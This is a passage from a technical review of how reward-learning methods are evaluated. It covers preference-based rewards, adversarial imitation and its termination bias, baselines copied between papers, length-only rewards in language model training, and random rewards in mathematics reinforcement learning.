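The transformer has the higher average in eight of the nine comparisons, and Yuan and colleagues consider it the more stable choice. This is the best evidence for the transformer and a good reason not to conclude from the 2023 re-run that the idea failed. But some of the gaps are tiny, and the two networks are close with IQL, the algorithm behind the original claim. The plain network's one win depends on hopper-medium-replay, where it scored 87.1 and the transformer 22.7, the reverse of the original result. Without that dataset, the transformer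 would lead that comparison by about 3 points.

Yuan and colleagues also report results on AntMaze, which Hejna and Sadigh did not cover. On the four mazes that Kim and colleagues had used, the transformer averaged 51.1 with IQL, close to its original 49.4, while the plain network averaged 51.7, up from 20.2 in the original paper. The human labels came from different people, which could explain part of the increase, but the plain network also scored higher with synthetic labels computed from the task reward, averaging 26.3 in Kim and colleagues' experiments and 57.5 in Yuan and colleagues'. The number of labels and the choice of clips may have differed between the two studies, but the original baseline was probably weak on AntMaze too.

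Across these papers, the plain network's score on hopper-medium-replay with IQL and human labels ranges from 11.6 to 87.1, and the transformer's from 22.7 to 84.5. Differences between papers in implementation and tuning have affected scores on this dataset at least as much as the choice of network.

### When baseline figures are copied

Researchers often copy baseline scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods, which saves compute. A score from the paper that introduced a method at least reflects an effort to make that method work. The transformer's 84.5 on hopper-medium-replay comes from such a paper, but the plain network's 11.56 comes from a paper whose purpose was to introduce a competing method. Researchers who copy the 11.56 therefore use a baseline that nobody had much reason to improve.

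Hejna and Sadigh's table shows how much this can matter, since it contains both the copied and the retuned scores for the plain network. Their own method would have beaten the copied scores by 11.6 points on average, but it lost to the retuned ones by about 4.5. Gao and colleagues also print the earlier scores next to their own, so readers can see how much of a gain depends on the source of the baseline. On the four Hopper and Walker2d datasets, their new method leads the plain network by 27.6 points using the copied figures and by 12.3 using their re-implementation.

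Scores for the shipped reward are also copied from one paper to another. Hejna and Sadigh took theirs from Kim and colleagues, whose agents averaged 73.6 on hopper-medium-expert with a standard deviation of 41. Yuan and colleagues report 107.4 for the same algorithm, dataset and reward, and their scores are also higher on the other three Hopper and Walker2d datasets. Using their four scores would raise the shipped reward's average over the eight datasets from 81.5 to 89.1. The retuned plain network, at 83.7, would then score below the shipped reward instead of above it.

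Agreement between papers is weak confirmation when their scores may come from the same source. Gao and colleagues' scores for the shipped reward match Yuan and colleagues' IQL scores to the first decimal on all eight D4RL datasets that both papers use. Independent runs would rarely match that closely. Copying scores can also spread mistakes. In Yuan and colleagues' table, IQL and TD3BC have identical scores, to the second decimal, on all three Walker2d datasets with the shipped reward. This is very unlikely for two different algorithms, so one set is probably a transcription error.

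Later papers also use Preference Transformer as a baseline. Rajaram and colleagues' SARA, for example, beat it on average, but this does not show that SARA would beat a well-tuned plain network.

Researchers were still copying baseline scores from earlier papers in 2026. In their work on reward-free representations, Yang and colleagues ran most of the preference-learning baselines themselves, but for DPPO, an earlier preference method, they used the original paper's scores on two pen-turning datasets. Their method scored 70.2 against DPPO's 76.3 on one and 89.0 against 75.1 on the other. They say where the figures come from, but readers cannot tell how much of either difference is due to the methods and how much to the two teams' training code.

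## Rewards learned from demonstrations

In most benchmark experiments on learning from demonstrations, the demonstrator is an agent trained on the benchmark's own reward, and researchers score the imitator by the same reward. That reward is then a ceiling, as it is with synthetic preferences. Behavioural cloning, which simply imitates the demonstrations, is a more informative baseline and needs neither a reward nor any practice in the environment. Whether a learned reward beats it often depends on when episodes end, how many recorded steps the researchers keep, and which score they use for tuning.

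### How a classifier becomes a reward

Many current methods are forms of adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016 with an algorithm called GAIL. A classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that a state-action pair came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent trains on a reward computed from $D$, and earns more when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's. The discriminator then trains on the agent's new behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

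If $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ measure how often the expert and the agent produce each pair, the best possible classifier is

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

When the agent behaves exactly like the expert, $D$ is 0.5 everywhere. A classifier that has learned nothing can also output 0.5 everywhere.

Researchers have several ways to learn a reward from $D$. AIRL (second row of the table) is a variant of GAIL meant to recover a reusable reward.

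| Reward | Sign | Value at $D = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$, used in GAIL | Always positive | 0.69 |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$, used in AIRL | Positive or negative | 0 |
| $\log D$ | Always negative | −0.69 |

All three increase with $D$, so they may look interchangeable. They are not when the agent's behaviour determines how long an episode lasts.

### A reward for staying upright

As with rewards learned from preferences, the sign matters when a fall ends the episode, because the agent collects nothing afterwards. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that this gives the learned reward a hidden bias. On Hopper, with $D$ fixed at 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, GAIL's reward gives a robot that stays up for $T$ steps a return of

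$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} 0.99^t \times 0.693 = 69.3\,(1 - 0.99^T).$$

The return is about 69 for 1,000 steps and about 13 for 20 steps, so the agent learns to stay upright even though the classifier contains no information about the expert. With $\log D$ the returns are −69 and −13, and the agent does best by falling as soon as possible.

Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper without demonstrations, keeping the classifier's output fixed at 0.5. The agent scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved from demonstrations. The same score from an agent trained with a learned classifier would look like evidence of reward learning.

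The same bias is harmful when the task is to finish quickly. In the researchers' example, an expert goes from a start to a midpoint and then to a goal, where the episode ends. An agent could instead step back from the midpoint once before continuing. The best classifier gives $D = 0$ for stepping back, 1/2 for the move to the midpoint and 2/3 for the move to the goal, so the rewards are 0, 0.69 and 1.10. The detour has a higher return than the direct route, 2.44 compared with 1.78, because the agent receives the reward for the first move twice. An agent trained with this reward to make a robot arm reach a block quickly failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

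AIRL's reward can be positive or negative. Early in training, the agent performs poorly and the classifier can easily tell its behaviour from the demonstrations, so most rewards are negative and the agent may learn to end episodes early.

The correction that Kostrikov and colleagues propose is to treat the end of an episode as an extra state that lasts forever, mark it with a flag, and let the classifier learn a reward $r_{\text{end}}$ for it. The return from the last step becomes

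$$r(s_T, a_T) + \frac{\gamma\, r_{\text{end}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $D$ is also 0.5 in the extra state, a robot that falls after 20 steps keeps earning 0.69 per step and also ends with a total of 69. With this correction, the robot arm learned its task.

The correction removes the bias but still reveals information about the task. If the expert never falls, it never enters the extra state, and the classifier can learn from the flag alone that falling is wrong. The documentation for imitation, a reward and imitation learning library, makes this objection and warns that some standard tasks require learning only the sign of the reward. In CartPole, an episode ends when the pole falls, so a reward of +1 everywhere is enough. In MountainCar, it ends when the car reaches the top of a hill, so −1 everywhere is enough. As with constant rewards in offline data, a good score on such a task is poor evidence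 that a method has learned what the demonstrator wanted.

By default, the library blocks GAIL, AIRL and preference-based methods from training on tasks with variable episode lengths. Cloning is exempt because it works on single steps and can't exploit episode endings. *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes a related benchmark collection with versions of common tasks that don't have informative endings. The collection also removes other clues, such as a score visible in the agent's observations.

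Researchers have not adopted fixed episode lengths everywhere. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search for new formulas that turn $D$ into a reward. They fixed episodes at 1,000 steps on simulated robots but not on simplified Atari games, where doing so significantly reduced performance. The drop could mean that the agents had been learning from when episodes ended, but fixed lengths can also slow training by adding steps in which the agent's actions no longer matter.

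*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes another remedy, for manipulation tasks that end on success. The method shifts the learned reward down until it is always negative, so the agent has a reason to finish. This works because the researchers know that ending the episode is good in these tasks and build that knowledge into the reward by hand.

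### Small tasks that isolate one fault

A score on a walking robot combines the effects of the learned reward, the training algorithm and how episodes end. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) instead introduces very small tasks that each test one skill or fault, and tests common algorithms on them with 15 seeds and mostly default settings.

Two of the tasks test for the termination bias. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or leave through an exit that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the agent should keep moving in the first task and exit in the second. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. A third did the opposite. On a task like Hopper, a researcher could easily mistake such a difference between implementations for a difference between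 algorithms.

Another task, RiskyPath, tests how a method handles chance. A shortcut leads to the goal half the time and to a penalty of 100 the other half. The original maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning method does poorly because it assumes the demonstrator could have chosen the lucky outcome. A later version that accounts for chance does well. In InitShift, the learner starts in a place the expert never visited. Every method that relied on demonstrations failed, while learning from preferences succeeded because it could compare the learner's own attempts.

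Behavioural cloning performed either close to the expert or close to random. It matched the expert at finding a nearby goal on a large grid and at deciding which half of a list of 50 numbers had the larger sum. It did badly at tracing a curve and at sorting numbers, perhaps because these tasks require it to generalise to new situations over several steps. The comparison favoured cloning in one respect, because each algorithm received 500,000 steps of expert data, as many as it had training steps, and adversarial methods are supposed to be most useful when demonstrations are scarce.

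### Half a million agents

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, tested the same family of algorithms on a much larger scale. They built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices, including the reward formula, the reinforcement learning algorithm and the design of the classifier. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, choosing all the settings at random in most runs. They judged each option by the 95th percentile of the scores of all agents that used it, which is roughly the best score someone could expect from trying 13 random combinations of the other settings. This gives each option a similar tuning budget, which few papers on new methods do.

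Their results confirm the termination bias. On tasks with variable episode lengths, GAIL's always-positive reward did much better than the alternatives without the extra end state, but adding that state removed the advantage. Longer episodes usually meant better behaviour in these tasks, so the bias towards them helped the agent.

A seemingly minor choice, rescaling the agent's observations to a common range, often had a larger effect than changing the reward formula or the reinforcement learning algorithm, which papers tend to emphasize. Rescaling could help or hurt, depending on the task.

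The study also corrected an unfair comparison. An earlier team, using a single set of hyperparameters, had concluded that adversarial imitation needs a gradient penalty, which stops the classifier's output from changing too abruptly. Orsini and colleagues got excellent results on four of the same tasks with no penalty. Without it, classifiers worked best with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, over a hundred times lower than the best rate for the agent, so a shared or conventional rate puts them at a disadvantage. On harder tasks regularisation helped, but ordinary techniques such as dropout often worked about as well as the specialised ones.

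### Human demonstrations change the ranking

Orsini and colleagues also compared demonstrations from trained agents with those from people on two tasks, in which a simulated hand opens a door or hammers a nail.

| Choice | Agent's demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward formula | AIRL's | GAIL's |
| Showing the classifier the actions as well as the states | Usually helps | Hurts |
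| Regularising the classifier | Less important | More important |

They suggest an explanation for the first row. With an ideal classifier, AIRL's reward minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from agent to expert, a measure of difference that becomes infinite if the agent visits a state the expert never visits. GAIL's reward minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is at most $\log 2$, about 0.69. A limited penalty is safer when the agent cannot match the demonstrations exactly. The agent could not match them here because the human demonstrators chose when to stop, while the agent always had to act for exactly 200 steps.

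That mismatch makes it harder to tell how much of the difference comes from human behaviour itself, such as pausing to think. Some of the human hammering attempts also appear to have failed. The results show that a ranking based on artificial demonstrations may not hold for human ones, but two tasks are too few to establish which formula is best for human data.

Park and Levine (2026) note in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that cloned policies in the real world often keep improving while they overfit the recordings. This effect is hard to observe in simulation with ordinary scripted demonstrations, but they reproduced it with scripted demonstrators that share key properties with people. Researchers who stop training a cloning baseline as soon as it begins to overfit may therefore be using an unnecessarily weak baseline.

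### Tuning on a reward the method is supposed to lack

People use imitation learning when they have no adequate reward function. Yet researchers usually tune an imitation method's hyperparameters using the environment's reward, which a real user would not have. A user who did have it could train an agent on it directly.

In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) measured how much hyperparameter selection matters for cloning, adversarial imitation and PWIL, a method that rewards the agent for staying close to the demonstrations without training a classifier. For each method and each of nine tasks, they trained agents with 100 combinations of settings and five seeds. They then simulated users who each tried 25 combinations and kept the one that scored best on a given measure.

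When the measure was the true reward, all three methods matched or exceeded the demonstrator on almost every task. On a pen-turning task, cloning did much better than the expert it copied, which the researchers attribute to the selection. With measures a real user could calculate, performance on the robot-hand tasks was much lower.

The best of these measures was the Wasserstein distance between the states the agent visits and those in the demonstrations, which is small when the two sets are similar. Users who chose both the method and its settings using this distance got policies about as good as the demonstrator on average. The learned reward worked poorly for making these choices, perhaps because in adversarial imitation it changes throughout training.

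A user could also tune on a different task that does have a reward. Hussenot and colleagues published results for every pair of tasks, and their averages are below. A random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1.

| Method | Settings chosen by the same task's reward | Settings chosen on another task |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Adversarial imitation | 1.05 | 0.56 |
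| PWIL | 0.99 | 0.62 |

Adversarial imitation ranks first when its settings are tuned on the true reward and last when they are chosen without it. With settings chosen on Hopper, it scored 1.19 on Hopper but only 0.08 on door opening. Behavioural cloning, also with settings chosen on Hopper, scored 1.01 on door opening. The averages include transfers of settings between very different robots, which a sensible user would avoid, and choosing settings by Wasserstein distance worked better than transferring them. Still, a comparison tuned on the true reward favours the method most sensitive to its settings.

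*A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) continued the practice, tuning its algorithms for the highest average reward. Chirra and colleagues, by contrast, selected their reward formulas by Wasserstein distance. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), which applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models, has a related problem. For some results, the researchers used the same judgments to choose which saved version of a model to report and to calculate its final score. They warn that these results may be optimistic.

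### How strong is plain cloning?

Adversarial methods became popular partly because they could match an expert from a few demonstrations when cloning could not. The usual explanation is that cloning's errors accumulate. A small mistake takes the agent to a state that the expert never visited, where it is likely to make another. An adversarial agent trains in the environment and can learn to return to states the expert visited.

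But the standard test also handicaps cloning. Researchers commonly keep only every twentieth step of each demonstration, so four demonstrations of 1,000 steps provide just 200 examples. Kostrikov and colleagues did this and acknowledged that it was meant to make the task harder. They wrote that cloning is competitive with GAIL when given complete demonstrations. Hussenot and colleagues kept all the steps because they saw little practical reason to discard any.

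*Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) re-examined ValueDice, an adversarial method that had appeared to beat cloning even without practice in the environment. Both methods were given one complete demonstration. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights, cloning nearly matched the expert, as ValueDice did. ValueDice's code already included another form of regularisation, so the earlier comparison had regularised ValueDice but not cloning.

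They also argue that cloning and ValueDice do nearly the same thing in this setting. Without practice, neither has any information about what to do in states missing from the demonstration. In a simplified case with a finite number of states and a discount factor of zero, they prove that the cloning solution is also optimal for ValueDice.

When the researchers kept only some of the demonstration steps, ValueDice stopped working and did worse than GAIL. The ranking of adversarial methods therefore depends on whether steps are dropped, a choice that also handicaps cloning. The tasks also help cloning, because these simulated robots start in similar positions and their movements involve no chance, so a cloned policy seldom strays far from the demonstration. Cloning's success here does not mean that it would cope with varied starting positions or unexpected disturbances.

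Comparisons that tune several methods do not always favour the adversarial ones. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank, 2021) automatically tuned a range of algorithms in one setup and mainly recommended considering non-adversarial methods.

Recent papers also show how hard it is to get a fair result from a rival method. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) found cloning weak when data was limited and left AIRL out of its results because it performed poorly despite extensive tuning. In *DERAIL*, one implementation of AIRL came close to the expert at tracing curves while another did worse than random, so such a failure may come from the code rather than the algorithm. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that the official code for LS-IQ, one of its baselines, did not reproduce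 that method's results, probably because of mismatched software versions.

### What a reward adds to a copied policy

The main argument for inverse reinforcement learning over cloning, which produces no reward function, is that a reward can train new agents when conditions change. Rewards learned from demonstrations can fail at this, as did some of the preference-based rewards that McKinney and colleagues retested. *EvIL* (2024) found that rewards from conventional methods consistently failed to train a good agent from scratch, even in the environment where the demonstrations came from.

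*Does Latent Context Help?* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2026) tested this use of a reward and two others on real ship traffic, with rewards learned from 3,186 voyages by 202 vessels in the Canadian Arctic. It examined whether a model needs a hidden variable for each vessel's preferences. Researchers usually compare a flexible neural network that has such a variable with a simple weighted sum that doesn't, and the network wins. The study added the missing control, the same network without the variable. This network predicted the moves of unfamiliar vessels 50.9% better than the weighted sum, and adding the variable made its predictions 16.5% worse, so the entire gain came from the more flexible network.

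Methods that directly learn a policy predicted the ships' next moves best. A network with memory of the voyage so far gave the actual move a typical probability of about 44%, compared with about 25% for GAIL, which also did worse than plain behavioural cloning. This test favours cloning and similar methods because they are trained to predict the next move.

The rewards ranked differently on other tests. The weighted sum predicted single moves worst but produced the most realistic complete routes, which deviated from the real ones by up to about 46 kilometres on average. The neural rewards produced routes 12 to 14 times too long. One possible cause is the termination bias, since a ship that earns a positive reward for each move stops earning reward when it arrives. But when the researchers froze the rewards and trained new agents on them, the neural rewards did better than the weighted sum,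 and their agents reached the destination in about 59% of voyages.

A paper that reported only one of these measures could have found either kind of reward better, depending on the measure. The study used three seeds and did not compare against a hand-designed reward, such as one that penalises distance and thick ice. It gives good evidence about which parts of a learned reward are useful, but it doesn't show whether a shipping company would do better to learn a reward or write one by hand.

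## Length and random rewards in language model training

Language models learn from rewards much as simulated robots do. The policy is the model, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the reward usually comes once, when the answer is complete. Some of the hand-written rewards that a learned reward should be able to beat are only one line long.

Training on human preferences has two stages. First, a network called a reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers, again through the Bradley-Terry formula. Then a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO adjusts the language model to increase

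$$R(x,y) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\right).$$

Here $R(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_0$ is the language model before this stage. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the new model $\pi$ from $\pi_0$. The penalty keeps the model from producing strange text that the reward model happens to score highly.

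A hand-written baseline replaces $R$ with a rule, such as a reward for longer answers or for putting the final answer in a box. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known solution and give a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

### A reward for length alone

Answers tend to get longer when a model trains on a learned reward. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the resulting improvement came from length, then trained models with length as the only reward. They used Llama-7B, a small model by today's standards, and three datasets. WebGPT contains general questions with human preferences, Stack has technical questions with preferences derived from upvotes, and RLCD has conversations with automatically generated preferences.

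To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped the answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the rewards before and after training within each group. The win rates in the table are the percentage of 500 test prompts on which a simulated judge, made up of language models, preferred the new answer to the original model's.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
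| Average length before and after training on the learned reward (tokens) | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the original model's longest answer out of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length reward was

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

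with a target $L$ that the researchers chose for each dataset. On WebGPT the target was 156 tokens, so an answer of 100 tokens earned 0.64, one of 156 tokens earned 1, and one of 230 tokens earned only 0.53. This rule matched the learned reward on all three datasets. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the small differences between the two rewards could easily be chance.

Training on length evidently changed more than the length of the answers. On WebGPT, the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may like long answers, but that preference alone does not seem to explain this result. The KL penalty, which kept the model close to a competent starting point, also contributed, since removing it lowered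 the length reward's win rate to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. The researchers suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model has to write more descriptive answers to reach the target length.

The reward models had learned something besides length. On RLCD, the reward model picked the preferred answer 80% of the time, while always choosing the longer answer was right 63.1% of the time. On WebGPT the gap was smaller, 61.5% against 55.7%. The extra accuracy on RLCD did not lead to a higher win rate, perhaps because making answers longer was the easiest way to increase the reward.

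The learned reward could also be improved. When the researchers balanced the Stack data so that preferred answers were no longer usually the longer ones, the resulting model wrote answers of only 148 tokens, and the judge preferred them to those from standard training 57% of the time. The same change left the WebGPT reward model close to guessing and produced a worse model on RLCD. On at least one dataset, then, results from the standard learned reward underestimated what preference learning can achieve, much as results from an untuned shipped reward can underestimate what hand design can achieve.

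Later evaluations corrected scores for length. In 2024, AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark that uses a language model as judge, added a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if both answers were equally long. This reduces the advantage of longer answers, but a high corrected score does not show whether training with a simple rule would have produced an equally good model.

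### Random rewards in mathematics training

When a program can check the answers, the reward for correctness is a hand-written rule. Researchers can test how much of a model's improvement depends on that rule by using a control reward, like the constant rewards in robotics data. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran several such controls on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model often used in this research.

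They trained it with GRPO, an algorithm that compares a model's answers with one another. For each problem, the model writes 16 answers, and each receives a reward $r_i$ of 0 or 1. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

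The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The table shows how much each reward raised this score.

| Reward | Which answers earn 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Those that match the known solution | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | Those that match a wrong majority answer, using only problems where the majority was wrong | 24.1 |
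| Random | Each with a probability of one half, whatever it contains | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put something in an answer box | 13.8 |

Majority-vote rewards look almost as good as rewards based on correct answers when both are compared with the untrained model. But majority-vote rewards beat random rewards by only 5.7 points, and correct-answer rewards beat them by 7.7. Several recent papers had proposed rewards that need few or no solutions and had tested them mainly on Qwen models. When Shao and colleagues retested two of these methods on other models, the methods often produced no gain.

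Among other model families, Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 mostly scored the same or worse after training with random or incorrect rewards. On AIME 2024, 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points with random rewards and 15.3 with correct ones. On AIME 2025, which was too recent to be in any of the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

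### A starting score that was too low

The gains also depend on how researchers measure the model before training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) evaluated many models with the same software, prompts and carefully chosen settings. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH-500, about 15 points more than in Shao and colleagues' evaluation.

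Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised figures. Most of the reported starting scores were much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the original model did when evaluated properly. Prabhu also worked on the standardised evaluation, so the two reports are not fully independent.

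The gains are much smaller when measured from a starting score of 64.3%. Random rewards brought the model to 70.8%, a gain of 6.5 points instead of 21.4. Correct rewards brought it to 78.5%, a gain of 14.2 points instead of 29.1, and the format reward left it slightly below the new starting score. These figures are rough because they combine two evaluation setups, and a better setup might raise the trained models' scores too. Measuring the gains properly would require running the original and trained models through the same setup.

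Part of the difference comes from the prompt. Shao and colleagues report on their web page *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that inserting meaningless placeholder text before the question raised the untrained model's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as random rewards did. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen's base models also did much better without the official chat template, the fixed text that marks a question as part of a dialogue. In their experiments, much of the apparent gain from training with the template only brought the model up to the score it already had without the template. Any reward used to train such a model should therefore have to improve it more than a better prompt does without training.

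### Habits from pretraining

Shao and colleagues' main explanation is that training strengthens useful habits the model already has. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to as much as 95.6%.

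Prompting or training models to use Python code also changed their scores. Making every answer begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python raised the score of the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so code only helps a model that reasons well with it. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for any answer containing the word "python". It soon used code in more than 99% of its answers, and its score rose at least as much as with the prompt. A one-line rule that ignores the mathematics therefore produced a large part of the gain from correct rewards, at least from this low starting score.

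Code doesn't explain all of the gains, because the incorrect-answer reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500 when only answers without Python could earn it. The format reward stopped helping under the same restriction. Training may also improve other habits, such as avoiding repetition. Rewarding incorrect answers may also provide some useful information, because a wrong answer can come from mostly correct reasoning.

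### Test problems seen in pretraining

Wu and colleagues argue that training with random rewards helps Qwen recall test problems it has already seen. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly reproduced the rest of the problem 54.6% of the time and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems released in May 2025, after the Qwen model, neither model completed any problem exactly. These results are strong evidence that Qwen's training data included MATH-500 problems, but they don't establish that random rewards work by helping the model recall the answers.

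To test that, the researchers generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance. Random rewards made training unstable and gave small gains at most. Inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, quickly ruined the model's performance.

The new problems could not have been in the training data, but they also differ in kind from those in MATH-500. They are long calculations with decimal answers, and the skills and habits that help with competition problems may not help with them. The correct reward was also more informative than usual because it gave partial credit for being close to the answer, while the random reward was still 0 or 1. A better test would use new problems similar to those in MATH-500.

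The model's habit of writing code may also be hard to separate from memory, because the habit may depend on recognising a familiar type of problem. Shao and colleagues found that the model kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which suggests it was doing more than recalling memorised answers. But it stopped writing code when they retold the problems with a different story.

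*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation by locating network layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall. For these tests, it counts a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This partly assumes the conclusion, since a model can also start solving a problem by learning the expected format or using code more often.

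### How the training algorithm could create a signal

Neither habits nor memory explains how a random reward could strengthen anything. It favours good and bad answers equally, so its effects should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the exception to clipping, which limits how far one round of training can change the model. GRPO computes the ratio $\rho$ of a token's new probability to its old one, and stops rewarding further change once the ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2. With random rewards, the average push on the token is then

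$$\begin{cases} +\mu \nabla \rho & \text{if } \rho < 0.8, \\ 0 & \text{if } 0.8 \le \rho \le 1.2, \\ -\mu \nabla \rho & \text{if } \rho > 1.2, \end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is a positive number and $\nabla\rho$ is the direction that increases the token's probability. If a token starts with a probability of 0.02, training pushes it back down once it exceeds 0.024. A token that starts at 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02, which is impossible, so it never meets this resistance. Likely tokens therefore tend to become even more likely. Wu and colleagues use the same mechanism in their explanation, but they think that the likely tokens belong to memorised answers.

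Experiments on clipping have produced conflicting results. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer improved the model reliably, though some runs improved by chance. Two of their three ways of avoiding clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which could itself have reduced the gain. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used similar settings in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, but their models often improved without clipping and sometimes became worse with it.

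Chen and colleagues also calculate that clipping is too weak to matter. It affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs, and they estimate that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But this estimate compares typical sizes, and with random rewards the unclipped part points in a different direction at each update. If these random contributions are independent, they largely cancel out, and a correction one seventeenth as large that always pointed the same way would match their combined effect after about 300 updates. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out an effect from clipping, although their experiments are still evidence against one.

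A comparison of algorithms supports the idea that the effect comes from the training method. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that with random rewards, performance stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL, while PPO and GRPO could raise or lower it considerably. They also tested GRPO on a simple choice problem without a language model, and it again favoured the options that were most likely at the start.

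Chen and colleagues propose instead that strong models benefit from random rewards whether or not they have seen the test. Their main example is a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. Without clipping, random rewards raised its MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before training broke down. A weaker Qwen model did not improve in the same way. But the researchers acknowledge that the models behind this Llama version also show signs of having seen MATH-500.

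Its starting score is also suspiciously low. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' evaluation, a much smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 scored 84.9%. They found that such models lose many points when a limit on answer length cuts off their reasoning. Chen and colleagues limited answers to 8,192 tokens, a quarter of the limit in the standardised evaluation of these models. Random rewards may therefore have helped mainly by making the model finish its answers within the limit.

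Their mathematical argument is also incomplete. If $n$ of $G$ answers are correct, random rewards lose, on average,

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

of the signal that would have favoured the correct ones. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. This fits the smoother training of strong models, but the loss is also 1.75 when only 2 answers are correct, and losing less of a useful signal does not by itself improve a model.

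*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, considers the disagreement unresolved because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. *Mirage or Method?* relates such surprising results to how well the pretrained model can already do the task, measured by whether it succeeds at least once in several attempts. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in their first version, but their revised abstract of February 2026 attributes the effect to clipping and warns that large gains on Qwen models may "not reflect genuine capability improvements".

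### Small tests and chance

Even with the right prompt, the same model can get very different scores on a small test. Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed that determines which answers the model samples. On AIME 2024 and another small test, the standard deviation between runs was typically 5 to 15 points. One question on AIME 2024 is worth 3.3 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, changed scores by up to 15 points, and running the same test on different computers changed them by up to 8 points.

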